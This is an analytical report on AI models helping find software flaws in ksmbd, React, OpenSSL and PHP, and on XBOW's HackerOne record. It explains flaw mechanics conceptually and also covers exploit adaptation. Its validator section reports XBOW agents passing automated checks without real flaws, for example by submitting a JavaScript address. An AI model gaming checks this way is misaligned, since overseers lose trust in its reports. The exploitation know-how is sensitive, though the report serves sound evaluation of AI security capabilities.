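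A success rate of 8% per run can still be useful, because runs are easy to repeat. If every run has the same chance *p* of success and the runs don't influence each other, the chance of at least one find in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 8% per run, that chance is about 63% for 12 runs and 90% for 28. These are rough estimates, because eight finds in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 15%. The chance of a find in 12 runs could therefore be anywhere from about 39% to 86%.

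o3 would more likely than not have passed a test on the Kerberos flaw under the twelve-attempt measure that OpenAI used for its capture-the-flag challenges. But solutions to those challenges are checked automatically, whereas in Heelan's test someone had to read each report to find out whether it was true. Twelve runs would have produced about one true report and three false ones, and more runs would have meant more reports to read.

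### 12,000 lines and an unknown flaw

Heelan then tested whether o3 could find the flaw without such carefully selected code. He gave it the handlers for all of ksmbd's commands, which fill one file of about 9,000 lines, together with the code that sets up and closes connections. This came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once. Among the other answers, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the handler for logging off.

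| | Session setup only | All commands |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 3,300 | about 12,000 |
| Tokens | about 27,000 | about 100,000 |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that found the Kerberos flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Runs that found the logoff flaw | Handler not included | Apparently 1 |
| True reports to false ones | 8 to 28 | about 1 to 50 |

Heelan mentions only one report of the logoff flaw, and Willison also believes that o3 found it in 1 of the 100 runs. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50, but he does not give the counts behind it or say whether the signal includes o3's report of the Kerberos flaw. If the ratio compares true reports with false ones, precision fell from 22% to about 2% when he gave o3 almost four times as much code.

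At a success rate of 1% per run, 100 runs have a 63% chance of finding a flaw at least once, and it takes about 230 runs to reach 90%. If 1% was the true rate for the logoff flaw, a repeat of Heelan's whole experiment would have had a better than one in three chance of missing it. Saving time by trusting only the reports that several runs agreed on might have worked for the Kerberos flaw with 3,300 lines of code, but with 12,000 lines it would have discarded both true finds.

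Later models still struggled with long inputs. In 2026 the code-scanning firm Semgrep gave several of them old flaws to find. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, they did poorly on a FreeBSD flaw when they had to read the full file. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, naming the right function in 7 of 8 attempts, but only after a wrong first answer.

### How the logoff flaw works

SMB version 3 lets a client attach several connections to one session. ksmbd can handle requests from these connections at the same time, in separate threads, and all of them use the session's single user record. The flaw arises as follows:

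1. A client logs in over connection 1 and attaches connection 2 to the same session.
2. Over connection 2, the client sends an ordinary request, such as writing to a file. ksmbd keeps count of how many threads are using the session, so that it doesn't delete the session too early. It keeps no such count for the user record.
3. Over connection 1, the client logs off. The thread that handles the logoff waits for unfinished requests, but only for those on connection 1.
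4. The logoff thread releases the memory that holds the user record and then clears the session's pointer to it.
5. The thread on connection 2 is still at work and needs the user record.

If the thread on connection 2 picked up the pointer before the logoff thread cleared it, the connection 2 thread uses memory that may now hold something else, perhaps data the attacker has placed there. If it looks up the pointer afterwards, it finds nothing there and the kernel can crash. o3's report contained this whole explanation, including the incomplete wait in step 3, along with a claim that an attacker could use the flaw to run code in the kernel.

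People had found similar flaws in this part of ksmbd before. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023) describes missing locks in ksmbd's handling of session setup and logoff. In October 2024 Namjae Jeon, who maintains ksmbd, fixed another use-after-free in session logoff, according to a mailing-list message from the kernel developer greg k-h (2024). o3 may have seen one or both of these in its training data, which would have made the new flaw easier to spot. But people had repaired the handling of the logoff command at least twice and still missed the flaw.

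### The fix that was not enough

o3's report also showed Heelan a mistake of his own. He had proposed to fix the Kerberos flaw with one extra line that cleared the session's pointer after ksmbd released the user record. The logoff handler already cleared the pointer and was vulnerable anyway, because a thread on another connection could use the record in the short gap between the two steps. The same could happen during a Kerberos login. Heelan knew that connections could share a session and had used this to trigger an earlier ksmbd flaw, but he had not thought of it here.

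He went back to o3's reports from the runs on session setup. Some contained the same mistake he had made, but others included a warning that clearing the pointer would not be enough because connections can share a session.

Heelan then wrote a second patch, which stops ksmbd from releasing the old user record before a Kerberos login. If Kerberos authentication succeeds, ksmbd compares the new record with the old one. It refuses the login if they belong to different users, and otherwise keeps the old record and discards the new one. The flaw that the first fix left open has its own identifier, CVE-2025-37924, and CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) lists scores of 9.8 and 7.8 out of 10 for it.

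This was a substantial contribution, since a flaw that remains after a supposed fix is easy to overlook. But o3's reports contained both good and bad advice about the same bug, and Heelan noticed the good advice only once he knew the answer. He was not sure he would have read the reports carefully enough to spot it among so many false positives.

### Fix, severity and exploit

The fix for the logoff flaw deletes four lines, so that ksmbd no longer releases the user record when a client logs off. Heelan wrote the patch, and the kernel's developers accepted it on 25 April 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) dates the public catalogue entry to 20 May, and Heelan published his account two days later. The flaw was therefore a zero-day when o3 found it in April, but a fix existed by the time the public heard of it in May.

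The fix took longer to reach some older kernels. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) lists versions from 5.15 up to, but not including, the corrected 6.12.28 as affected, along with some later versions. Kalashnikov, in *[PATCH 6.6] ksmbd*, later adapted Heelan's patch for the 6.6 series.

There is little agreement on how serious the flaw was. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists the Linux company's preliminary score alongside those from the public catalogue cve.org and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). All three scores use the same ten-point system and assume that the attacker already has an ordinary account.

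| Source of score | Score out of 10 | Attacker's access | Difficulty of attack | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cve.org | 8.8 | Over a network | Low | Stolen data, altered data, crash |
| NVD | 7.8 | On the machine itself | Low | Stolen data, altered data, crash |
| Red Hat | 4.7 | On the machine itself | High | Crash |

None of these is entirely convincing. Red Hat's view of the difficulty seems the most realistic, because an attacker has to get two requests to overlap at the right moment. But ksmbd exists to serve other computers, and o3's report describes requests arriving over network connections, which supports cve.org's view of access. Linux distributors disagreed just as much. According to CVELogic, Ubuntu gave the flaw high priority, SUSE moderate and Red Hat low, while Debian called it unimportant. This may be partly because ksmbd is switched off on most systems.

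The Kerberos flaw, which Heelan found by hand, was probably the more dangerous of the two. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker can trigger it every time, without a race between threads, and needs no password if the server allows guest logins.

Heelan did not build an exploit for the logoff flaw. His post does not include a proof of concept either, so the public evidence that the flaw is real consists of o3's explanation, his own reading of the code and the developers' acceptance of the fix. In an online discussion, he called the bug real but probably hard to exploit because of the tight timing, and added that he had not tried. He thought that ksmbd had other flaws that would suit an attacker better. o3's claim that the flaw could let an attacker run code in the kernel therefore remained untested. (Heelan studied how well later models write exploits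 in a separate experiment in 2026.)

Some vulnerability databases give the impression that an exploit exists. CVELogic labels the flaw "Exploit Available" because the NVD tagged two of the flaw's references as exploits. These are probably Heelan's post, which contains no exploit, and the Hacker News discussion, since they are the only links OSV lists apart from code changes and catalogue pages. Tenable's *CVE-2025-37899* also links to a third party's code repository named after the flaw, but the link doesn't show that the code works. Despite its label, CVELogic cites an estimated 0.05% likelihood of exploitation.

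### What Heelan supplied

o3 wrote the report, but Heelan did a good deal of the work around it:

- He chose the target, a part of the kernel that attackers can reach over a network and in which he had already found flaws.
- He selected the code, so that o3 did not have to search the millions of lines in the rest of the kernel.
- He told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws.
- He explained how ksmbd works and which threats mattered.
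- He read the reports and recognised the true one.

Heelan did not know that the logoff flaw existed, so he could not have steered o3 towards it. He also tailored his selection of code less in the runs that found it, since he included every command handler. In that respect the logoff find is better evidence of o3's ability than the eight Kerberos finds.

Heelan's reading of the reports was the hardest part of the work to replace. In the Hacker News discussion, a user called Retr0id pointed out that Heelan knew this code very well, which put him in a good position to tell true reports from false ones. Someone without that knowledge might have sent the maintainers every plausible report, though nearly all of them were wrong. Another user, moyix, suggested letting a model send inputs to a running copy of ksmbd until KASAN, a tool that detects misuse of memory in the kernel, reported an error.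 A race like the one in the logoff handler might still take many attempts to trigger.

Later in 2025, *slice*, by a researcher who goes by noperator, showed how much of the preparation and sorting could be automated. It used GPT-5, which OpenAI had also rated below High, to look for the Kerberos flaw again. CodeQL, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns, scanned all 26,400 lines of ksmbd and flagged 1,722 possible use-after-free flaws. Limiting the distance between the functions involved reduced these to 217. The small model GPT-5 mini rejected all but nine, and GPT-5 examined those in more depth and kept only the Kerberos flaw. The procedure found it in all 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35.

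noperator knew which flaw to look for and wrote the CodeQL search with it in mind, so a perfect score does not show how well the method would find unknown flaws. GPT-5 may also simply have been better at the task than o3. Still, the false reports almost disappeared. One run produced a second report, which noperator had not yet checked. It seems likely that much of the noise in Heelan's results came from asking o3 to search thousands of lines and judge what it found in a single step.

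### A first, or a lucky guess

Heelan wrote that models like o3 could make expert researchers much more efficient, even if the models never improved, but were not about to replace them. He saw a reasonable chance that o3 could solve, or help solve, a problem that fits into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. His figures support this only for someone prepared to run the model many times and read the results.

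Some press coverage claimed more than Heelan did. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* called it the first time an AI model had discovered a flaw in a system as complex as the kernel. Heelan said only that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding this type of flaw, in which connections running at the same time share an object. Google's Big Sleep had used a model to find a flaw in SQLite the year before, so Beebom's claim depends on whether SQLite counts as complex enough. Tech Monitor described the logoff flaw as critical, but that label applies only to scores of 9.0 and above, and all three scores are lower.

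Luck played a part in Heelan's discovery, since o3 apparently found the flaw in only one run out of 100. Some people thought he had just been lucky, and one compared o3 to a stopped clock that is right twice a day. But a random guess would be unlikely to include the second connection, the missing count and the incomplete wait, all of which had to be right for the explanation to work. Guessing at random among 3,300 lines also wouldn't find the same known flaw in 8 runs out of 100. Heelan's results look more like those of fuzzing, where most attempts fail but a success isn't considered a fluke.

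A reader named Ryan objected in the comments on Heelan's post that language models only predict text and do not reason about code, and that it was no surprise the new flaw resembled the one Heelan had used as a test. Ryan argued that Heelan had really made the discovery himself while going through the model's false positives. Heelan replied that he was making no claim about human-like understanding and would happily replace "comprehend" with "solve". He found it more useful to treat a model like a fuzzer and sample many answers. As long as the answers could be checked reliably, he argued, it would not matter if 99% of them were nonsense.

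Heelan is right that a model's usefulness doesn't depend on whether it truly reasons. But his own part was essential, as Ryan argues, because o3 produced the true report alongside dozens of false ones and could not identify the true one. It would be fairest to credit both Heelan and o3 with the discovery.

One success shows that o3 could find an unknown flaw in kernel code, given 100 attempts and an expert to read its reports, but not how often it would do so with other programs, other types of flaw or less experienced users. People who ran o3 on their own software and got nothing useful had little reason to write about it, so published successes will make the model look better than it was. Heelan's other ksmbd bugs could have provided a fairer sample. He promised to report how o3 did on all of them but published no such results on his blog in 2025.

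The case also doesn't show whether o3 could exploit the flaw, and OpenAI's vulnerability clause requires exploitation as well as discovery. Heelan never asked o3 to exploit it, so the lack of an exploit is not evidence that o3 would have failed.

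## Later case reports: React, OpenSSL and PHP

In Heelan's experiment, o3 could only read code and write an answer. By the end of 2025, customers could use coding agents, which are models that can also run programs, check the results and try again. Agents are better suited to finding flaws because they can test whether a suspected flaw is real. It is also harder to say whether the person or the agent found a flaw, since they may go back and forth many times before finding it.

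### React

React is a code library that many websites use to build their pages. Its Server Components feature runs part of that code on the website's server. On 3 December 2025, React's developers announced a critical flaw in this feature, CVE-2025-55182, that let attackers run their own code on the server. The flaw became known as React2Shell.

Andrew MacPherson, a principal security engineer at the digital wallet firm Privy, studied React2Shell with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had rated below High the month before, and with other coding agents. He wanted to reproduce the flaw and see how much the model could help with real vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes three approaches:

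1. MacPherson asked the model to examine the patch and identify the flaw it fixed. This failed.
2. He sent many more prompts, refining them as he went. This failed too.
3. He guided the model through the steps a security tester would normally take. They set up a local test environment, considered where an attacker could get in, and fuzzed the software.

During the third attempt, the software behaved unexpectedly. MacPherson investigated and found CVE-2025-55183, a flaw that React's developers did not know about.

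In both failures, the model had a patch showing which lines had changed, so it was looking for a known flaw in a small area. That should be easier than finding an unknown one. The model evidently gained more from running the software under an expert's direction than from reading the code.

The new flaw concerns Server Functions, which run on the server but can be called from a visitor's browser. For example, one might take a visitor's name and reply "Hello" followed by the name. An attacker can send a reference to one of the site's own functions instead of a name. When the server converts this reference to text for the greeting, it gets the function's source code and sends that to the attacker. The React Team's *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (2025) gives an example in which the leaked code contains a database key.

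The attack works only if the site has a function that turns its input into text in this way. It also exposes only what programmers wrote into the code, so secrets kept in the server's settings stay safe. The React Team rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, or Medium. For a leak like this, a proof of concept differs little from an exploit, because the request that demonstrates the flaw also returns the code.

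### Who found the React flaws

OpenAI wrote that its agent "surfaced unexpected behaviors" and that the process led to the discovery of several vulnerabilities. A day later, though, MacPherson (2025) wrote in *Finding React vulnerabilities as part of our security work at Privy* that the model "did not 'find' vulnerabilities on its own". He said it sped up slow, routine work such as reading a large codebase, revising test set-ups and trying unusual inputs, while people formed the hypotheses and checked the results.

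In both accounts, an expert directed the work. They differ mainly in emphasis, and outsiders can't tell who thought of the decisive test without a log of the sessions. MacPherson also calls the model GPT-5.1-Codex, without the "Max", but this doesn't affect the rating because OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026.

React's credits support one previously unknown vulnerability resulting from the AI's findings, not the three that The Decoder reported. On 11 December the React Team published the source code leak together with a more serious problem, rated 7.5 (High), in which a malicious request sends the server into an endless loop. The first fix for the loop was incomplete, so the problem ended up with two CVE numbers. MacPherson writes that Privy's work led to flaws of both kinds, and that other researchers found some of the endless loops independently.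 The React Team credits him only with the leak. It credits the loops to RyotaK and Shinsaku Nomura, and the team itself found the case that the first fix missed.

The dates do not quite fit either. OpenAI says the discovery took one week, but the React Team's timeline lists MacPherson's report of the leak on 3 December, the day React2Shell became public. OpenAI may have counted the time up to the public notice on 11 December. If so, the discovery itself took a day at most, and an agent's help may have mattered more than OpenAI's account suggests.

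OpenAI used the React case to show how much its models' cyber skills had improved. In the same announcement, it rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, and it did not think the find cast doubt on its ratings.

### OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an encryption library that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Experts have examined it for decades, and the flaws that remain are usually hard to find. The security firm AISLE started analysing it with an automated system in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*.

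AISLE (2025) first announced that it had found three of the four OpenSSL vulnerabilities to receive CVE numbers so far that year. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve more, some dating back to 1998. AISLE says its "autonomous analyzer" found all twelve. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, counts five more among the seven that OpenSSL fixed on 7 April. AISLE therefore had a part in finding 20 of the 23 flaws, or 87%.

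OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve January flaws Low, one Moderate and one High. The High-rated flaw, CVE-2025-15467, makes the program write past the end of a memory buffer. It can let a remote attacker run code, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities*.

The Moderate flaw, CVE-2025-11187, is in the code that opens PKCS#12 files, which store encryption keys and certificates. These files include a check value that lets a program detect tampering, along with settings for calculating that value. OpenSSL used some of these settings without checking that they were valid, so a malicious file could crash the program or make it write outside the memory it had reserved.

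AISLE's part in this flaw was smaller than its announcement implies. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the discovery to Fort and a colleague at AISLE, and also to Hamza, a researcher at another firm, Metadust. Tom's Hardware reported that AISLE had issued fixes for all twelve January flaws, but OpenSSL credits the fix for this one to Tomáš Mráz. Fort counts AISLE's fixes as accepted by OpenSSL for half of the findings.

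"Autonomous" is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear how much AISLE's staff did between the system's output and the reports that OpenSSL received. TechRadar explains that the system gives each suspected flaw a priority score and tries to reduce false positives, and it mentions praise for the quality of AISLE's reports. But OpenSSL's count of accepted flaws doesn't show how many false alarms the staff threw out. If they threw out 50 for every true find, the system would be about as noisy as o3 was on ksmbd, and if they threw out none, it would be far better.

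AISLE credits its system as a whole and does not name the model inside it, so nobody can compare the finds with a particular rating. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE as saying it found and reported the January flaws in the fall and winter of 2025. At that time, OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High, and Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. If AISLE was using a model from either company, it found at least 15 flaws in some of the world's most carefully checked code with a model that its developer had not placed above a cyber threshold. That would be much more impressive than one lucky find, though most of the credit might belong to the scaffold.

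### PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia and sites built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Both can arise when PHP has to abandon a request halfway through.

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. The first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, works like this:

1. An attacker sends a request that brings PHP close to its memory limit.
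2. PHP starts adding an item to an internal list and marks the slot as in use before it has finished filling it.
3. The request reaches the limit at that moment, and PHP abandons it.
4. While cleaning up, PHP reads the unfinished slot as if it held a real value. If the attacker has managed to put data there, PHP treats this data as its own.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, is a use-after-free. A PHP process handles many requests in turn. After a fatal error, it may keep the address of memory that belonged to the old request and use that address while handling the next one.

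The first of these problems is related to a flaw in PHP's memory limit that the security researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004, according to *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* by Calif, the security firm where he now works. Esser considered the 2004 flaw so serious that he kept his exploit private. In 2024, after an outside audit, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the current flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody could show a way to attack it, every possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one. Work stalled for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure.

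In the summer of 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme for securing widely used free software. Calif started on PHP on 30 July and within days had outlined an attack on WordPress. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run code on PHP servers. OpenAI's team reported the same underlying problem that day, and the cloud security firm Wiz did so on 24 August.

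According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the audits used models from OpenAI and Google, so Wiz presumably used the Google model. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, credit "frontier AI" with making Wiz's exploits practical.

OpenAI had treated its leading models as High since February, and almost certainly treated GPT-5.6 Sol the same way. The PHP flaws therefore can't show that the model was wrongly treated as below High. At most, they could cast doubt on a judgement that it was below Critical. But a model must work without human help to count as Critical, and Calif's researchers were closely involved.

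Calif worked in OpenAI's programme by invitation, so it is also not quite an ordinary customer. OpenAI's own team is not an outside user. Wiz made its discovery independently and is the clearest outsider of the three, although the exact model it used is unknown.

### What the PHP researchers contributed

Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP thoroughly with AI. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and Calif's own earlier search had found nothing an attacker could exploit by default. Calif thought the difference this time was that its researchers began "asking the right questions", based on Esser's work from 2004. The model was strong, but someone with twenty years' experience of PHP had directed its search.

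People had also chosen where to look in most of the earlier cases, including the searches of ksmbd by Heelan, SQLite by Big Sleep and the React patch by MacPherson. OpenSSL may be an exception, because AISLE searched the library broadly and found flaws in more than eight of its subsystems.

The PHP case involved full exploits, unlike the kernel and React cases. Calif attacked WordPress first and later built reliable exploits for the two main ways of running PHP on a server. Tzadik and colleagues took over test sites running WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in. They also read the memory of PHP processes, which may hold passwords and keys.

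MacPherson, who blogs as AndrewMohawk, also tried to work out the flaws from rumours before the fix was out. His first idea was wrong, as he describes in *Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026). He could later trigger both flaws, but to run a command he also needed the exact memory addresses inside the PHP process. These depend on the server's hardware and set-up, so an attacker has to adapt the attack to each kind of server.

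Tzadik and colleagues say AI made the greatest difference to this adaptation. With the models' help, they built and adapted exploits for several applications in hours, which they consider to be at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve. That may be slightly overstated, since Esser and two commercial firms wrote exploits for the related flaw by hand in 2004. But modern servers have better protections, and PHP's own developers had known about the problem for two years without finding an attack, while Calif reported one after 12 days. If models can do this reliably, maintainers can no longer safely delay fixing a flaw on the grounds that nobody knows how to exploit it.

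### The leak and the attacks

PHP's developers, the finders and several large hosting companies kept the flaws secret for more than two months. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Supposed screenshots of successful attacks followed. MacPherson thought some were convincing, while others looked AI-generated. PHP brought the release forward to 21 October, as EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reported. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

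Many people feared that attackers with AI would act faster than website owners. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation at that point.

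Later coverage sounded more alarming. In early November, Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit in its headline as ravaging servers. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws widely exploited. Attacks may well have spread after October, but these phrases are weaker evidence than SC Media UK's specific account. In December, Irei was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

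The repair was incomplete. On the day of the release, Tzadik and colleagues wrote that it removed every variant of the problem. Four weeks later, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) traced one of them to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes a later flaw. If something interrupts PHP while it is replacing a visitor's stored session, an attacker who controls the new data could run code on the server.

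### How the High rating changed outside work

In December 2025, MacPherson could try to reproduce React2Shell with a model that OpenAI offered to paying customers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out the vetting scheme that came with OpenAI's first High rating, and OpenAI later used React2Shell to illustrate the scheme. If an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for a proof-of-concept exploit for React2Shell, the system flags the conversation, while vetted defenders have wider access.

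This makes finds from before and after February 2026 hard to compare. The later models are stronger, but their best-known finds also come from people OpenAI has vetted or invited, who are likely to be more skilled than the average customer and may meet fewer refusals. Any of these differences could cause a rise in the number of serious finds.

### Selection in published successes

Published discoveries are also a poor way to compare models, because people rarely write about searches that found nothing. Suppose one model finds a serious flaw in 1 of every 100 searches and another in 1 of every 10. If people run 1,000 searches with the first model and 100 with the second, each will find about ten flaws. Anyone who reads only the announcements will think the models are equally good.

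The companies involved also have reasons to publicise successes. OpenAI used MacPherson's find to promote a new model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited it too. AISLE sells the kind of system it used on OpenSSL. Their accounts may still be true, but the best-supported facts are those the maintainers confirmed, such as that a flaw existed, how severe it was and who reported it.

A few failures became public because a success followed. Heelan reported how many of his runs failed, OpenAI described MacPherson's two unsuccessful approaches, and Calif mentioned its earlier search of PHP. Someone who spent a month on PHP with GPT-5 and gave up would probably not appear in any public report.

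AISLE's 87% share of OpenSSL's flaws is not a success rate, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found and any mistaken reports that AISLE made. Maintainers see more of the failures. From July to mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict. These figures don't give a failure rate for AI either, because some of the reports surely came from people working without it, and a duplicate may describe a real flaw that someone else reported first.

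Some successes are also missing from the public record, because criminals and intelligence agencies do not announce the flaws they find and honest researchers wait for a fix before publishing. The public cases may therefore make a model look more reliable than it is while understating what people have already done with it.

One well-documented find is enough to refute the claim that a model can't help an expert find an unknown flaw. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High on the grounds that it was inconsistent, and testing that requires a record of failures as well as successes.

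| Date of find | Software | Model | Rating at the time | What people contributed | Exploit built? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Linux kernel (ksmbd) | o3 | Below High | Chose the code and type of flaw, read the reports | No | 4.7 to 8.8 |
| December 2025 | React | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other agents | Below High | Directed the tests and fuzzing, checked the results | Proof of concept that leaks source code | 5.3 (Medium) |
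| August 2025 to early 2026 | OpenSSL, 20 flaws | Not identified | Unknown, but no OpenAI model was High when AISLE found the first 15 | Built the system; checks before reporting unclear | Unclear | January's twelve: 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low |
| August 2026 | PHP (Calif) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly High | Supplied the idea from earlier research, worked with the model on exploits | Yes, including on WordPress | 9.2 |
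| August 2026 | PHP (Wiz) | Probably a Google model | Unknown | Chose the targets, worked with the models on exploits | Yes, on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla | 9.2 |

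## The field record of autonomous testing firms

XBOW, a security start-up, sells a system that runs penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's website to find flaws before criminals do. From 2024 XBOW also ran the system on other companies' websites and reported what it found through HackerOne, a platform that manages bug bounties. By June 2025 it had submitted about 1,060 reports. The companies that received them decided which were valid, so the record includes rejections, which published case reports usually leave out.

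### How XBOW searches a website

HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW could not test them all. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company first used language models and staff to read each company's rules on what outsiders may test. They made some mistakes, and one company that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. The system then scored websites on features such as login forms, firewalls, underlying technology and the number of reachable addresses. It also compared text and screenshots to find near-identical copies of a site, since a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

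XBOW tests each site with a team of agents that specialise in different types of flaw. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, compare the coordinating program to an experienced manager. The program tracks what the agents have learned about the site, ranks the leads and assigns tasks.

*Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes how XBOW tests a site. Each agent gets one part of the site and one type of flaw to look for. At each step it chooses an action, such as a terminal command or a short program, and XBOW vets the action, runs it and shows the agent the result. After 80 steps XBOW usually replaces the agent with a new one, because the old one has built up false assumptions by then. A full test involves hundreds of these searches.

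### Validators

XBOW checks the vulnerabilities its models report with validators, which automatically test whether someone can really trigger each one. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt compares finding vulnerabilities to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test is 99% accurate, only about 1% of positive results are correct. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so even a model with good judgement would produce mostly false alarms. Letting the model run commands does not solve this. One agent read the password file on its own machine and mistook it for the website's.

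XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it, where possible, with ordinary code that involves no AI:

- In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker makes a website run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. The agent supplies a web address, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to see whether the code really runs on the right site.
- In SQL injection, an attacker slips commands into a website's database. The agent supplies one request that tells the database to wait a second and another that tells it to wait five. The validator sends both and measures the difference.
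- To test for forbidden access to files, XBOW can hide a random string on the server if the owner cooperates. An agent that returns the string must have got in.

The agents sometimes got past the validator without finding a real vulnerability. One submitted an address that was JavaScript code, so the code ran without any flaw in the website. Another relied on the absence of a browser protection that XBOW had mistakenly switched off. In an online discussion, Dolan-Gavitt, who posts as moyix, called exploits hard evidence that a language model can't fake, but his own examples show that this is true only if the validator has no loopholes.

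Validators also have trouble with flaws that depend on what a program is supposed to do. Some home storage devices deliberately let their users read every file, so reading a file doesn't prove that the device has a flaw. To look for mistakes in access rules, XBOW's staff planted secret strings by hand in private parts of Redmine, a project management program, and an agent then found a way around Redmine's permissions. The method can work for such flaws, but it takes more human preparation.

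### What people still did

XBOW says its system is fully autonomous and needs no human input. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor, the company's founder, says that people choose the website and may supply extra information such as login details, and the system then works alone. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, he says, engineers look for ways to improve the system.

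XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submitting it. HackerOne co-founder Prins explains in *Welcome, Hackbots* that the platform requires a human expert to investigate and confirm anything an AI system finds. XBOW has not published how many findings its reviewers rejected. De Moor put the system's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, but the companies' verdicts reflect both the system's work and the reviewers'.

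The word "autonomous" has caused some confusion. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) uses the HackerOne reports to challenge the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concluded that fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible. XBOW's system seems to search a chosen website and exploit flaws in it without help, but that is a much smaller job than a whole attack on a company, and people still chose the targets and checked the reports.

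### First place on HackerOne

XBOW had already reached 11th place on the US leaderboard with 65 reports, using an early version of its system. In June 2025 it took first place, with a score nearly 25% higher than its closest human rival's, according to TechSpot. It also came first on the global leaderboard for the second quarter of 2025. According to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), XBOW then stopped competing for rank to concentrate on customers.

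XBOW published the outcomes of its reports in June:

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw |
| New | 33 | Nobody had read the report yet |
| Pending | 125 | The company was still reviewing the report |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone else had already reported the flaw |
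| Informative | 209 | The company saw no flaw that called for action under its rules |
| Not applicable | 36 | The company or XBOW closed the report as invalid or irrelevant |
| Total | 1,044 | |

Companies had accepted 433 reports, or 49% of the 886 with an outcome. Duplicates usually describe real flaws, and counting them raises the share to 72%. Most of the rest were marked "informative", which does not always mean the report was wrong. XBOW says many of these reports concerned software from other suppliers or types of flaw that the companies had excluded.

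The outcomes add up to 1,044, but XBOW gives the total as nearly 1,060. XBOW also writes that companies confirmed every submission as a real security problem, which is inconsistent with its own figures. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports 285 vulnerabilities, perhaps from a different date or a narrower count.

XBOW reports that over the previous 90 days, companies rated 54 of its submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 ratings are more than twice the number of reports the companies had accepted, so the 54 critical ratings do not establish 54 confirmed critical flaws. Even if every duplicate, unread and pending report had a rating, as well as the 16 reports missing from the table, at least 70 ratings would have to belong to reports closed as informative or not applicable.

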